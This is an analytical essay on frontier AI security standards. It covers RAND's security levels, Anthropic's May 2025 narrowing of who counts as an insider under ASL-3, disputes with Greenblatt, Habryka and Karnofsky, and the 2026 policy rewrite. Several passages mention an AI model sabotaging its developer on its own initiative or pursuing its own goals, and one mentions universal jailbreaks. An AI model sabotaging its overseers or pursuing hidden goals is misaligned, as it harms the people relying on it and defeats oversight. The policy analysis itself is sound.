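An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. The attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop are likely to know several flaws that defenders don't, so a company needs more independent layers than the attacker has flaws that could defeat them. Eight copies of the same product would not count as independent layers, since one flaw could defeat them all.

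Most developers were far from the top tier in 2025. A co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the SL5 draft, estimated in the talk *Security* that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker said none of this is publicly stated, so the estimate is an informed guess.

In 2024, RAND wrote of its top security level that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. One missing piece is a sealed device that runs a model and returns answers but cannot release the weights. Banks and certificate authorities guard cryptographic keys with similar devices, but a key is tiny, while a model fills many chips that must work together. RAND also expected companies to need help from national security agencies.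 Anthropic cited RAND's assessment in 2026 when it stopped promising to protect against states on its own.

Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still listed the sealed device, a tamper-proof module for weights, as something to build. More than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among the field's needs.

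The SL5 Task Force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft concentrates on the work that takes longest, such as constructing secure buildings and designing chips with the right protections, which takes manufacturers years. A developer must therefore pay for much of SL5 before it knows whether it will need it. The draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, among others, but this does not commit either company to adopting it. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement.

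Specifications for the levels are now appearing. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, included a RAND standard for SL3 and the SL5 draft (NIST, 2026). NIST then published a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

Prices are much scarcer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, says that building full-scale facilities at SL5, the top level, would take "tens of billions in funding". The figure has no breakdown and covers whole data centres, which are expensive even with ordinary security, so the extra cost of SL5 can't be worked out from it. Nevo suggested first building small pilot facilities that would run finished models but not train new ones. SL4 seems to have no comparable public estimate, even though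 Anthropic now recommends it to the industry for some of the most dangerous capabilities.

Nevo proposed that the government own the SL5 facilities, because companies have too little reason to build them. If a foreign state secretly tampered with a model to exploit it in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. If only one developer spent heavily on security, it would also fall behind rivals that spent the money on better models. Gekker and colleagues likewise want public investment in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. They disclose that several of them work for Irregular, a security firm that could profit from their recommendations, and RAND had outside reviewers look for bias. This conflict of interest might affect how much public money they recommend, but the incentive problem they describe exists regardless of who sells the solution.

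## What did Anthropic change in May 2025, and who counts as an insider?

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 Security Standard to a model, Anthropic rewrote one of the standard's footnotes, which reduced the number of its own people whom the standard had to stop from taking a model. The security measures that slow researchers most are the ones that keep researchers from doing this. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates. Whether that is right depends mostly on how many people have the kind of access the new footnote describes, and Anthropic has not published that number.

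### The footnote

Anthropic kept "internal employees" on the list of attackers that the standard had to stop and changed only footnote 11, which qualifies that term. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". The exception had covered only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, but it now covered anyone who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state.

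Anthropic also defined "basic insider" and "sophisticated insider", which it had not done in version 2.1. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access. The definitions don't consider skill, so an expert hacker in the finance department who can't get such access is a basic insider.

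The size of the excluded group may depend mainly on who can request access to the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access with temporary access. If that plan worked, few people have permanent access, and the excluded group consists mostly of those who may request temporary access. That could be a few dozen researchers or most of the technical staff. Anthropic also did not explain what it meant by "systems that process model weights". The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, guessed that the phrase covers everyone who can do more with the weights than use the model through a restricted, trusted interface. If so, the group could include a large share of Anthropic's employees.

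The table compares the two versions for different kinds of employee.

| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights; acts alone | In scope | In scope |
| Has access; acts out of greed or a grudge | In scope | Out of scope |
| Has access; takes a bribe from a criminal gang | In scope | Out of scope, though the gang itself is still in scope |
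| Works for a state that has targeted Anthropic | Unclear | Out of scope |

The last row is unclear for version 2.1 because Anthropic contradicted itself. The main text excluded states that target the company through "insider compromise", but the footnote excluded only the highly sophisticated people whom a state might recruit. The new footnote removed that contradiction, so the change was close to a clarification where states are concerned. For employees acting for themselves or for criminals, it reduced what Anthropic had committed to. This reduction also moved ASL-3 further from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders with substantial access as well as criminal gangs.

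Anyone who read only the main text would have missed all of this. The list of attackers had not changed, and in the executive summary Anthropic still described the standard as high protection against "non-state attackers", a term that includes an employee who steals a model for money.

Anthropic still had defences against these employees after putting them out of scope, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. It also repeated its promise to keep improving its protections, though it tied that work only to "higher security levels" in version 2.2, after tying it to preparing for ASL-4 in version 2.1. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic again promised better mitigations against "more sophisticated insider threats", but gave no date. Because of the footnote, Anthropic no longer had to show that its defences against these employees were good enough before it declared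 the standard met.

### Would a thief help amateurs build weapons?

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog at the back of the policy, one for each of the two thresholds that called for ASL-3.

The weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical training. Anthropic argued that the danger lies in large numbers of them gaining access to a model without its safeguards. It said this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets around a model's protections, than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

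Much of this is plausible. A jailbreak can spread through a single forum post, and anyone with an account can try it. A stolen model needs expensive computers and someone competent to run it, and a thief with commercial motives would have reason to keep it secret. Greenblatt was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security against theft matters less at this threshold. He guessed that the models of the time, without any safeguards, would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year, and he didn't think weaker security for Claude Opus 4 over a limited period was a very big deal.

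But Anthropic compared only how likely the two events were, not how long they would last. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic expected to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, which it could not do for a stolen copy. As a hypothetical example, suppose a jailbreak and a leaked model each gave the same number of people unguarded access, the jailbreak for two weeks and the leaked model for two years. The leak would provide 52 times as much access, so the jailbreak would be the larger problem only if it were more than 52 times as likely. Assuming equal numbers favors the case for worrying about theft, since few people can run a large model. Still, Anthropic's argument requires a comparison of this kind, and the changelog contains none.

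Greenblatt's own objection is that as models become more valuable, people with no interest in weapons will want to steal them. A copy stolen for money could later spread widely, and it would become more dangerous as people learned to get more out of the same weights. The strength of this objection depends on how a stolen copy would reach the public. A competitor would probably guard its copy, while an employee with a grudge might publish it.

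The claim about a small number of employees also undercuts Anthropic's position. If few people can take the weights, only those few need to work under strict controls, and the standard could have covered them at modest cost. Otherwise, the risk is larger than Anthropic acknowledged. The company could answer that these few are its most valuable researchers and that their time is expensive, but it did not make that argument, and the changelog does not mention cost.

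### Would a thief want an automated researcher?

The other threshold is reached when a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the risk at this threshold "generally" does not depend on theft of the model's weights. The worry was that an AI system working inside the company might sabotage it on its own initiative, for instance while writing the company's code. Protecting the weights from theft would not prevent that.

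Anthropic was right to require additional safeguards against sabotage at this threshold, but sabotage is a poor reason to weaken protection against theft, because a model can carry both risks. Greenblatt pointed out that a model able to replace junior researchers would also be fast, cheap and better than any human at some narrow tasks, so it could speed up AI development for whoever held it, which might be a company less careful than Anthropic or an adversary. He guessed that a model just past the threshold would make AI research go 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

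Anthropic accepted this reasoning at the next threshold up, where it required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It defined dramatic acceleration as two years of average progress in one year. It had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold meant roughly a 1,000-fold gain in a year (35 × 35 = 1,225).

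That threshold is high. Anthropic estimated that the yearly 35-fold gain came from 4.2-fold growth in computing power and 8.4-fold improvement in methods. Faster research does not by itself produce more chips, so if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, methods would have to improve more than two and a half times as fast to reach the threshold. Greenblatt's estimate was higher. He thought Anthropic might not need ASL-4 until AI was speeding up research something like fivefold, and that the company might be slow to measure the speedup.

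Models between the two thresholds would have only ASL-3 security. It is hard to see why theft should hardly matter for a model that speeds up research twofold if it matters a great deal at threefold. Greenblatt concluded that the lower threshold should require ASL-4 security. One could reply that less secure companies will soon train equally capable models, so protecting Anthropic's models would do little good. Greenblatt answered that Anthropic meant its policy to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed it. That standard is fair because Anthropic wrote in the policy that it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt these safeguards.

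In May 2025 this argument concerned future models, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 over weapons risks. It became more pressing in February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the automated-researcher threshold but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Criminals who use an employee's access

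Greenblatt's most practical objection applies at both thresholds. Criminal gangs remained in scope, and they commonly get into a company by taking over an employee's account or computer, which gives them that employee's permissions. He argued that if Anthropic cannot stop an employee from taking the weights, it may not be able to stop a gang posing as that employee. The strength of this objection again depends on how many people have access, because a gang that can target any of thousands of people has an easier task than one that must reach one of a particular fifty.

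Anthropic's own analysis supports part of this. Of the six routes of attack in its ASL-3 report, Anthropic put the compromise of employees' devices first. But two-party authorisation may stop an impostor using a hacked account, who lacks the physical security key and has to deceive a colleague, while a dishonest employee has both the key and the colleague's trust. A company can therefore be well protected against impostors but badly protected against its own staff, though the gap is probably not as large as the new footnote allows.

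The distinction is less clear when an outsider bribes or coerces an employee. RAND's experts had thought a crime syndicate more likely than not to succeed in bribing an insider at an average technology company, and Anthropic's report also mentions attackers who coerce employees into helping them. The policy doesn't specify whether it covers a theft by a gang that is in scope working through an accomplice who is not. A strict reader could hold Anthropic responsible for stopping the gang whatever route it takes, while a lenient one could excuse any theft in which an employee with access took part.

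The change also made it harder for staff to monitor compliance with the standard. Greenblatt observed that the easiest way for security-minded employees to judge their company's defences is to ask how easily they could take the weights themselves. Under version 2.1, an employee with access who concluded that this would be very easy could report it through Anthropic's channel for breaches, but version 2.2 no longer covered that weakness.

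### Eight days

Anthropic had been working on its ASL-3 safeguards since at least October 2024, when it published its plans for them. On 31 March 2025 it revised the policy but did not change the insider footnote. It rewrote the footnote on 14 May, and on 22 May it released Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 protections were in force.

The next day, Greenblatt accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements". The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published the new text with a marked-up comparison and explained the change in the changelog, which Greenblatt appreciated. Its ASL-3 report also listed "basic insiders" among the attackers in scope. But the main text of the announcement, the part most people would read, did not mention that the company had narrowed the standard the week before.

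Greenblatt also asked whether Anthropic had already broken its policy. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it, which could be well before the public launch. Such security takes months to build, so Anthropic's security on 22 May was probably much the same as on 13 May. If it met the requirement in the old footnote, Greenblatt saw no reason to rewrite the footnote. He therefore suspected that it met the new requirement but not the old one, in which case Anthropic may have been out of compliance for a time before the change.

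He also described ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

- It might have met the old bar with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. For example, it could have deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the new text took effect.
- A late security assessment might have turned up a gap, which Anthropic then covered with temporary measures until the revision. Greenblatt thought it would be bad to depend on a last-minute assessment.
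- Anthropic might have concluded only after 14 May that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4. He hoped this was wrong, since it would mean the company reached the decision at most eight days before release, and it would be worse still if the company had put off its tests until the bar came down.

The weakest step in Greenblatt's argument is the assumption that Anthropic would not have changed the text if it had met the old standard. Companies also revise rules they are following, because the rules are too burdensome or because someone has decided they serve no purpose. When a reader of his post asked why a company that invests in safety would resist stronger security, Greenblatt himself pointed to the burden on research, such as having a second person inspect the code for every unusual operation on the weights.

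The timing still counts against Anthropic. If the company had simply concluded that the threat did not justify the protection, it could have said so on 31 March, when it was already editing the policy. A change in the final week suggests that the approaching deadline prompted it. Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it had said it expected, so it was evidently checking itself against the standard item by item. A company would notice a clause it could not satisfy during such a check. None of this establishes a breach, and the deadline could equally have prompted a legitimate clarification.

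As of May 2026, Anthropic's page of policy updates recorded no lapse over insider security. This is weak evidence that the company complied, because it does sometimes disclose lapses. In October 2024, for example, it volunteered that it had finished a round of tests three days late. But the page would also record no lapse if executives had never classed the episode as one, and under the policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what ambiguous wording meant.

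### Two readings inside the company

Holden Karnofsky gave the most informative account so far of what Anthropic's staff thought they were building. He had developed the idea of safety frameworks with METR, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its framework. In 2026 he wrote that there had been confusion about what the company was trying to achieve with ASL-3 security.

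Some people read Anthropic's security commitment as requiring that even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights be unable to steal them. Karnofsky thought this was ambitious but unrealistic in the time that Anthropic turned out to have. Others thought the commitment did not require Anthropic to withstand sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky considered this lower standard achievable but not very ambitious, and thought Anthropic probably met it even without its limits on outgoing data.

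This makes Greenblatt's suspicion somewhat more plausible. The lower reading matches the text only from 14 May 2025. Before then, the footnote excluded only highly sophisticated people whom a state had compromised, so an employee with access who acted for money was in scope. If the company could not realistically have stopped such employees by May 2025, it could not easily have met the old text.

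Karnofsky did not write that Anthropic had ever been out of compliance, and he did not date the two readings. He described the stricter goal as making theft by these employees impossible, but the old policy promised only to be "highly protected" and to mitigate "most insider risk". A company could keep that promise without reaching the stricter goal.

His account also suggests that the stricter reading did some good. If the lower bar required so little, the staff who built the limits on outgoing data went beyond it, perhaps because they believed the standard demanded more. Karnofsky considered those limits a reasonable use of effort, though he worried that the focus on model weights had taken attention away from duller, general security work. When Greenblatt's critique appeared in 2025, one commenter expected more changes of this sort and predicted that they would feel like necessary updates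 to people inside the company, and Karnofsky's account reads very much like that.

### The cloud companies

The footnote caused a second dispute in November 2025, when *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, by Oliver Habryka, argued that ASL-3 must hold against espionage by the cloud companies that host Claude. Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host its models, as Amazon and Google already did. Habryka had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier, and he published it after the announcement because he feared that Anthropic's security was getting weaker.

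Habryka's argument requires that none of Anthropic's exclusions apply to the cloud companies, and he considered two of them. The first covers the ten or so non-state groups that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Habryka argued that a cloud company would not need such attacks against machines in its own buildings, and that if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, the list would be much longer than ten. The second covers sophisticated insiders. He took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors, which would rule out an Amazon executive.

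Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, publicly said that ASL-3 protections also apply at the cloud companies. Habryka asked whether that meant the providers could not extract the weights even if their senior executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly by email that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, wrote in the thread that the May update put the scenario out of scope, which he described as separate from Clinton's point. Anthropic's side therefore argued both that its partners' security was adequate and that it had never promised to stop these executives. The two claims are compatible, but relying on the second suggests that Anthropic was not sure of the first.

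Both sides had evidence for their use of "insider". Karnofsky cited a page on insider threats by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access form a natural category, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons everywhere and a company already has a selfish interest in keeping the group small and vetting it. Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and none shared Karnofsky's reading. Someone in the thread searched RAND's report on securing model weights. One phrase there, "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", implied that others could be insiders too, but nearly everywhere else the report mentioned only employees.

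The layout of the policy favours Habryka's reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic dealt with partners' computers under a separate heading. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic also required those partners to have insider-threat protections, which suggests it regarded their staff as people to defend against.

The choice of definition changes the size of the excluded group enormously.

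| Definition of a sophisticated insider | Who is out of scope | Estimate in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka's | Anthropic's own people with access to systems that process weights | 50 to 100 |
| The footnote's wording, extended to partners | Anyone at Anthropic or a cloud company with access to those systems | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| Karnofsky's | Anyone at Anthropic or a partner with authorised access to the weights | No figure, but more people inside Anthropic than outside |

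Both figures came from Habryka. The smaller was what he and the people he asked had expected when they read the policy, and the larger was his understanding of what Karnofsky was proposing. They were all guessing from outside. The smaller group would fit within the loosest of RAND's SL3 caps, 100 people, while a group of 2,000 to 3,000 would be 20 to 30 times that cap.

Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he did not believe thousands of people at the cloud companies had it. He was "not sure (even after asking around) why this is worded the way it is", referring to the footnote's broader phrase about access to systems. The amendment was only six months old, and the policy that contained it was his main job. If he could not find out why the company had chosen those words, outsiders were unlikely to work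 out whom they covered.

His clarification helped Anthropic by making the excluded group much smaller, but hurt it by putting most of the cloud companies' staff back in scope, because people who work near the machines, or manage those who do, usually have no authorisation to access the weights. Habryka replied that his original argument therefore stood. Karnofsky agreed that partners' employees with physical access but no authorisation were in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners, and the judgement was not his to make.

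Another commenter wrote that Amazon's Nitro system gives no Amazon employee of any rank access to customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that staff who control the building and the hardware are a harder problem than staff who control only software, and pointed again to Anthropic's paper on data centres. The NCC Group review is the best evidence in the exchange, but it covered only one provider, and Anthropic uses at least three.

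The participants also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft at current levels of AI ability. A critic on Twitter called the idea absurd because the executives would risk prison and lasting damage to their company. Habryka thought there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He mentioned Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as a precedent for large companies committing serious fraud under commercial pressure.

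Even if the critics were right about the odds, Habryka had a point about the text. Anthropic had listed the kinds of attackers it would withstand, and had not limited the list to those with a strong motive. Habryka did not consider the company's conduct especially reckless, and he had long thought its security promises unrealistically aggressive. But he argued that a promise should mean what an ordinary reader would take it to mean. He suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it.

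Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage. He also said the dispute had made him more doubtful that a policy should be so detailed, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will reduce risk most. Three months later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

### What Anthropic could disclose

The change to the text is documented. The suspicion that Anthropic made it to avoid breaching its commitments is an inference, as is the claim that the cloud companies could take the weights. A few facts known only to Anthropic would do much to settle both.

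One unknown is how many people the footnote excluded in May 2025. If it was about 100, Anthropic's argument about a small number of employees was reasonable and "minor revision" was a defensible label. If it was in the thousands, the company had given up protection against a large part of its technical staff, and criminal gangs, which were still in scope, had many more accounts to target.

Greenblatt's suspicion depends more on when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4. If that was after 14 May, the company never had to meet the old footnote for that model. If it was earlier, Anthropic needed either controls that satisfied the old wording or temporary substitutes that gave the same assurance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to see any plan for substitutes, so if Anthropic relied on them, there is probably a document that the outside reviewer of its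 procedures could ask to see. Anthropic has good reasons to keep its defences secret, but disclosing a rough headcount and a date would help a thief very little.

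## Why did Anthropic stop promising protection against state attackers?

Anthropic's footnote about insiders narrowed ASL-3, the tier it was about to apply. Anthropic intended ASL-4, the next tier up, to protect model weights from states that specifically targeted the company. It never defined or applied ASL-4, and in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026, it stopped promising to do so. It now recommends protection of roughly that strength to the whole industry, but has committed to following the recommendation itself only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or if all of them are equally careful.

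### The tier Anthropic never defined

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any model that needed ASL-3. A company that has already built a powerful model has a strong reason to write lenient rules for it, and this promise would have made Anthropic write the rules first.

Anthropic removed the promise in March 2025, which the journalist Garrison Lovely reported as a retreat. Anthropic had explained the removal in its changelog, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups, so defining each level's tests in advance would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds every time it upgraded its safeguards.

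The point about grouping is fair, since a model might become a good AI researcher long before it could help a weapons programme. But the new promise was weaker, because by the time an upgrade brings a review, the company already has the more dangerous model. Seven weeks after the change, Anthropic activated ASL-3, having written almost nothing about ASL-4.

The promise came from one requirement in versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, which said that a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic described ASL-4 as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" and specified little more than that, whereas ASL-3 had a list of attackers, four criteria and an approval procedure. The requirement still constrained Anthropic, because the company had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

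### One plan for the company, another for the industry

For each dangerous ability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the safeguards the company plans to have whatever its competitors do and those it thinks every leading developer should have. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
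|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that theft won't make small teams much more dangerous; precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than anything in past catastrophes | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use; advise governments on detection and response | Security near RAND's SL4 |
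| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | Report on the model's abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it | A strong argument that it will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Research projects on extreme security; central records of AI development; other published goals | Security near SL4, and controls on insiders with the most access |

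The last row is the old ASL-4 requirement, which is now a recommendation for developers in general. In 2025, Anthropic had to protect a model against state attackers if the model dramatically accelerated AI research. Since February 2026, it has had to work on ambitious security projects and publish reports about such a model.

SL4 may also be too low for this row. RAND reserved SL5 for defense against the few operations that the most capable states care about most, and one of those could plausibly target a model that can replace a large AI research team. Anthropic ties the requirement to the strongest attacker outside "a credible industry-wide safety regime", so it would rise if a determined superpower stayed outside such a regime and fall if every serious rival joined.

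By the same reasoning, Anthropic adds that companies inside the regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all subject to the regime, this would settle Habryka's complaint about the cloud companies, at least for models that automate research. No such regime existed when Anthropic wrote the clause.

The same row contains the strictest language about insiders that Anthropic has published. It recommends that even malicious employees with maximal access should gain no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. To achieve this, developers would need internal controls or monitoring strong enough to restrain their most privileged engineers and chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats its own security standard covers. The two texts don't contradict each other, because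 they deal with models of different ability, but Anthropic has committed itself only to the earlier, weaker one.

The recommendation in the first row is weaker than Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard, which covers organised criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic asks other developers only for precautions against opportunistic thieves. This fits its argument from May 2025 that jailbreaks matter much more than theft when the concern is amateurs building weapons.

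### What happened to ASL-3

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but changed what it promises about them. The 2025 policy required executives to conclude that the company met the standard of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety goals introduced with version 3.0, Anthropic repeats the same words as something it hopes and expects to achieve. It promises that its protections will be as rigorous as they are now, but not that they will reach a particular level of effectiveness, because attackers adapt.

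That caveat is honest, since nobody can guarantee that a defence will hold against next year's attacks. But the 2025 policy addressed this problem by requiring the company to check again and act on a bad result. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of the old promises to delete the weights or stop training comparable models. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a list of controls with a promised outcome, and it has now gone back to promising measures instead.

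### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic explains when it would follow the stricter recommendations. Its two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant.
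- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it does.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

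These commitments leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are equally advanced, and one of the rivals has poor security. The appendix does not oblige Anthropic to delay, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic describes a situation close to this as its reason for rewriting the policy. Its executives, and in some cases its board, would use their judgement to decide whether to go ahead with SL3-level protection or worse.

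Evidence is another difficulty, as Anthropic acknowledges. A company seldom knows how well its rivals protect their weights, because they have the same reasons for secrecy as Anthropic does. An executive who wanted to avoid a delay could easily say that the evidence about competitors was too weak.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic mainly argues that developers face a collective action problem, because the risk to the world depends on what all of them do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be more dangerous than if the careful developer had kept going.

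This argument applies quite well to theft. Suppose five companies have equally good models and a foreign intelligence service wants one. If one company reaches SL4 and the other four stay at SL2, the service steals from one of the four, and the expensive security has protected the company's own property more than the world. The argument fails when one company's model is clearly better than the rest, because a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic's commitment for the case in which it leads is a response to this weakness.

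The need to keep up with competitors is also a stronger argument against pausing research than against spending more on security. A developer can spend more on security and continue its research, though the expense and the slower work may cause it to lose some ground. Anthropic's case therefore depends on the claim that a company acting alone could meet the required level of security only by stopping its research.

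Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry, and RAND did not call SL4 impossible. Anthropic quoted RAND on SL5 only to illustrate scale, and it had never defined ASL-4, so it could not say exactly which requirement was out of reach. Anthropic would have given better evidence by estimating how long it would take to reach SL4 and how much that would slow research.

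Anthropic also blamed the thresholds. It had expected them to mark clear moments when it could tell governments and other companies that a danger had arrived, but they did not. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests. The company could then no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing such easy tests did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

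Unclear test results alone explain why thresholds failed to persuade outsiders, but not why Anthropic would drop a promise about its own conduct. The old policy already required the company to assume that a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If crossing the threshold requires security that the company can't build, then unclear tests are enough to stop its work.

Karnofsky gave a related reason, that a promise a company cannot realistically keep puts pressure on its staff to find that the promise does not yet apply. Anthropic was exposed to this pressure at the time. Only two weeks before the new policy, it had found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the junior-researcher threshold, and the next threshold up required protection against states. Assessors who know that a positive finding would halt their company's main product may unintentionally interpret a borderline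 result in the company's favor. Removing that consequence removes the pressure, but it also means that an honest positive finding leads to less action.

Anthropic's last reason was political. It had hoped that by the time models became this dangerous, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could build alone. Instead, it found that policymakers cared more about competitiveness and growth, and that safety had little support in Washington. This reason has dated faster than the others. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that voters' hostility to AI and data centres helped to define the November 2026 midterm election, and that the House Democratic leader had called AI regulation a top priority.

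### Why not use the escape clause?

In a footnote to version 2.2 of its old policy, Anthropic had already written that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including Anthropic's, and press the US government to act.

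By its own account, Anthropic could not have used this clause in February 2026. The clause required a competitor to be doing something dangerous, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one company paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic wanted to change the policy before it reached the higher thresholds, but the clause could apply only once a competitor had passed one or was about to.

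Using the clause would also have been awkward. Anthropic would have had to accuse a named or easily identified rival of endangering the world, without most of the evidence it needed about that rival's models and security. It would then have had to admit that its own safeguards were weaker than it believed the danger required.

Version 3.0 reversed the burden of proof. Under the old policy, strong safeguards were the default, and Anthropic needed evidence that a competitor was reckless to drop them. Now the default is Anthropic's own plan, and the strong safeguards become binding only if there is evidence that competitors are not reckless. Usually nobody can tell what competitors are doing, and in that case Anthropic is no longer bound by the strong safeguards.

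Anthropic could have kept the promise and filled in the blank tier, ASL-4, with requirements that were easy to meet. It rejected this option, saying it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. The company deserves credit for that, because few outsiders could have told a weak ASL-4 from a strong one, and it would have kept its reputation for binding commitments.

### How outsiders judged the rewrite

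GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It welcomed the new reports and goals because they increase transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Its main worry was that other developers might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without replacing them. Whether the change did good overall would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how those developers reacted.

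Version 3.0 also comes closer to meeting the standard Habryka had pressed on Anthropic three months earlier, that a promise should mean what an ordinary reader takes it to mean. Its readers will not think Anthropic has promised to protect its models from foreign intelligence services. But the clarification came only after people had relied on the old text, including some who joined or supported the company because of it.

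In 2023, METR had asked developers not to revise these policies in a rushed or opaque way. Anthropic explained the rewrite publicly and at length, so it was not opaque. METR's later work for Anthropic concerned the new reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report to examine how Anthropic had assessed the danger of a model pursuing its own goals.

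In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to how Anthropic reasons under the new system. He found several places in the August report where the company in effect conceded his objections but left its conclusions unchanged. He wrote that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. That is a sensible way to read a statement of intent, but it is a bad sign for a document that replaced a set of rules, because rules work only if people take them literally.

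In April 2026, Anthropic responded to some early readers by clarifying that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit. Version 3.1 added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the appendix on competitors did not require it. Anthropic accurately called this a clarification, since nothing had ever prevented it from pausing. The new wording expresses an attitude and does not restore the obligation that Anthropic had removed.

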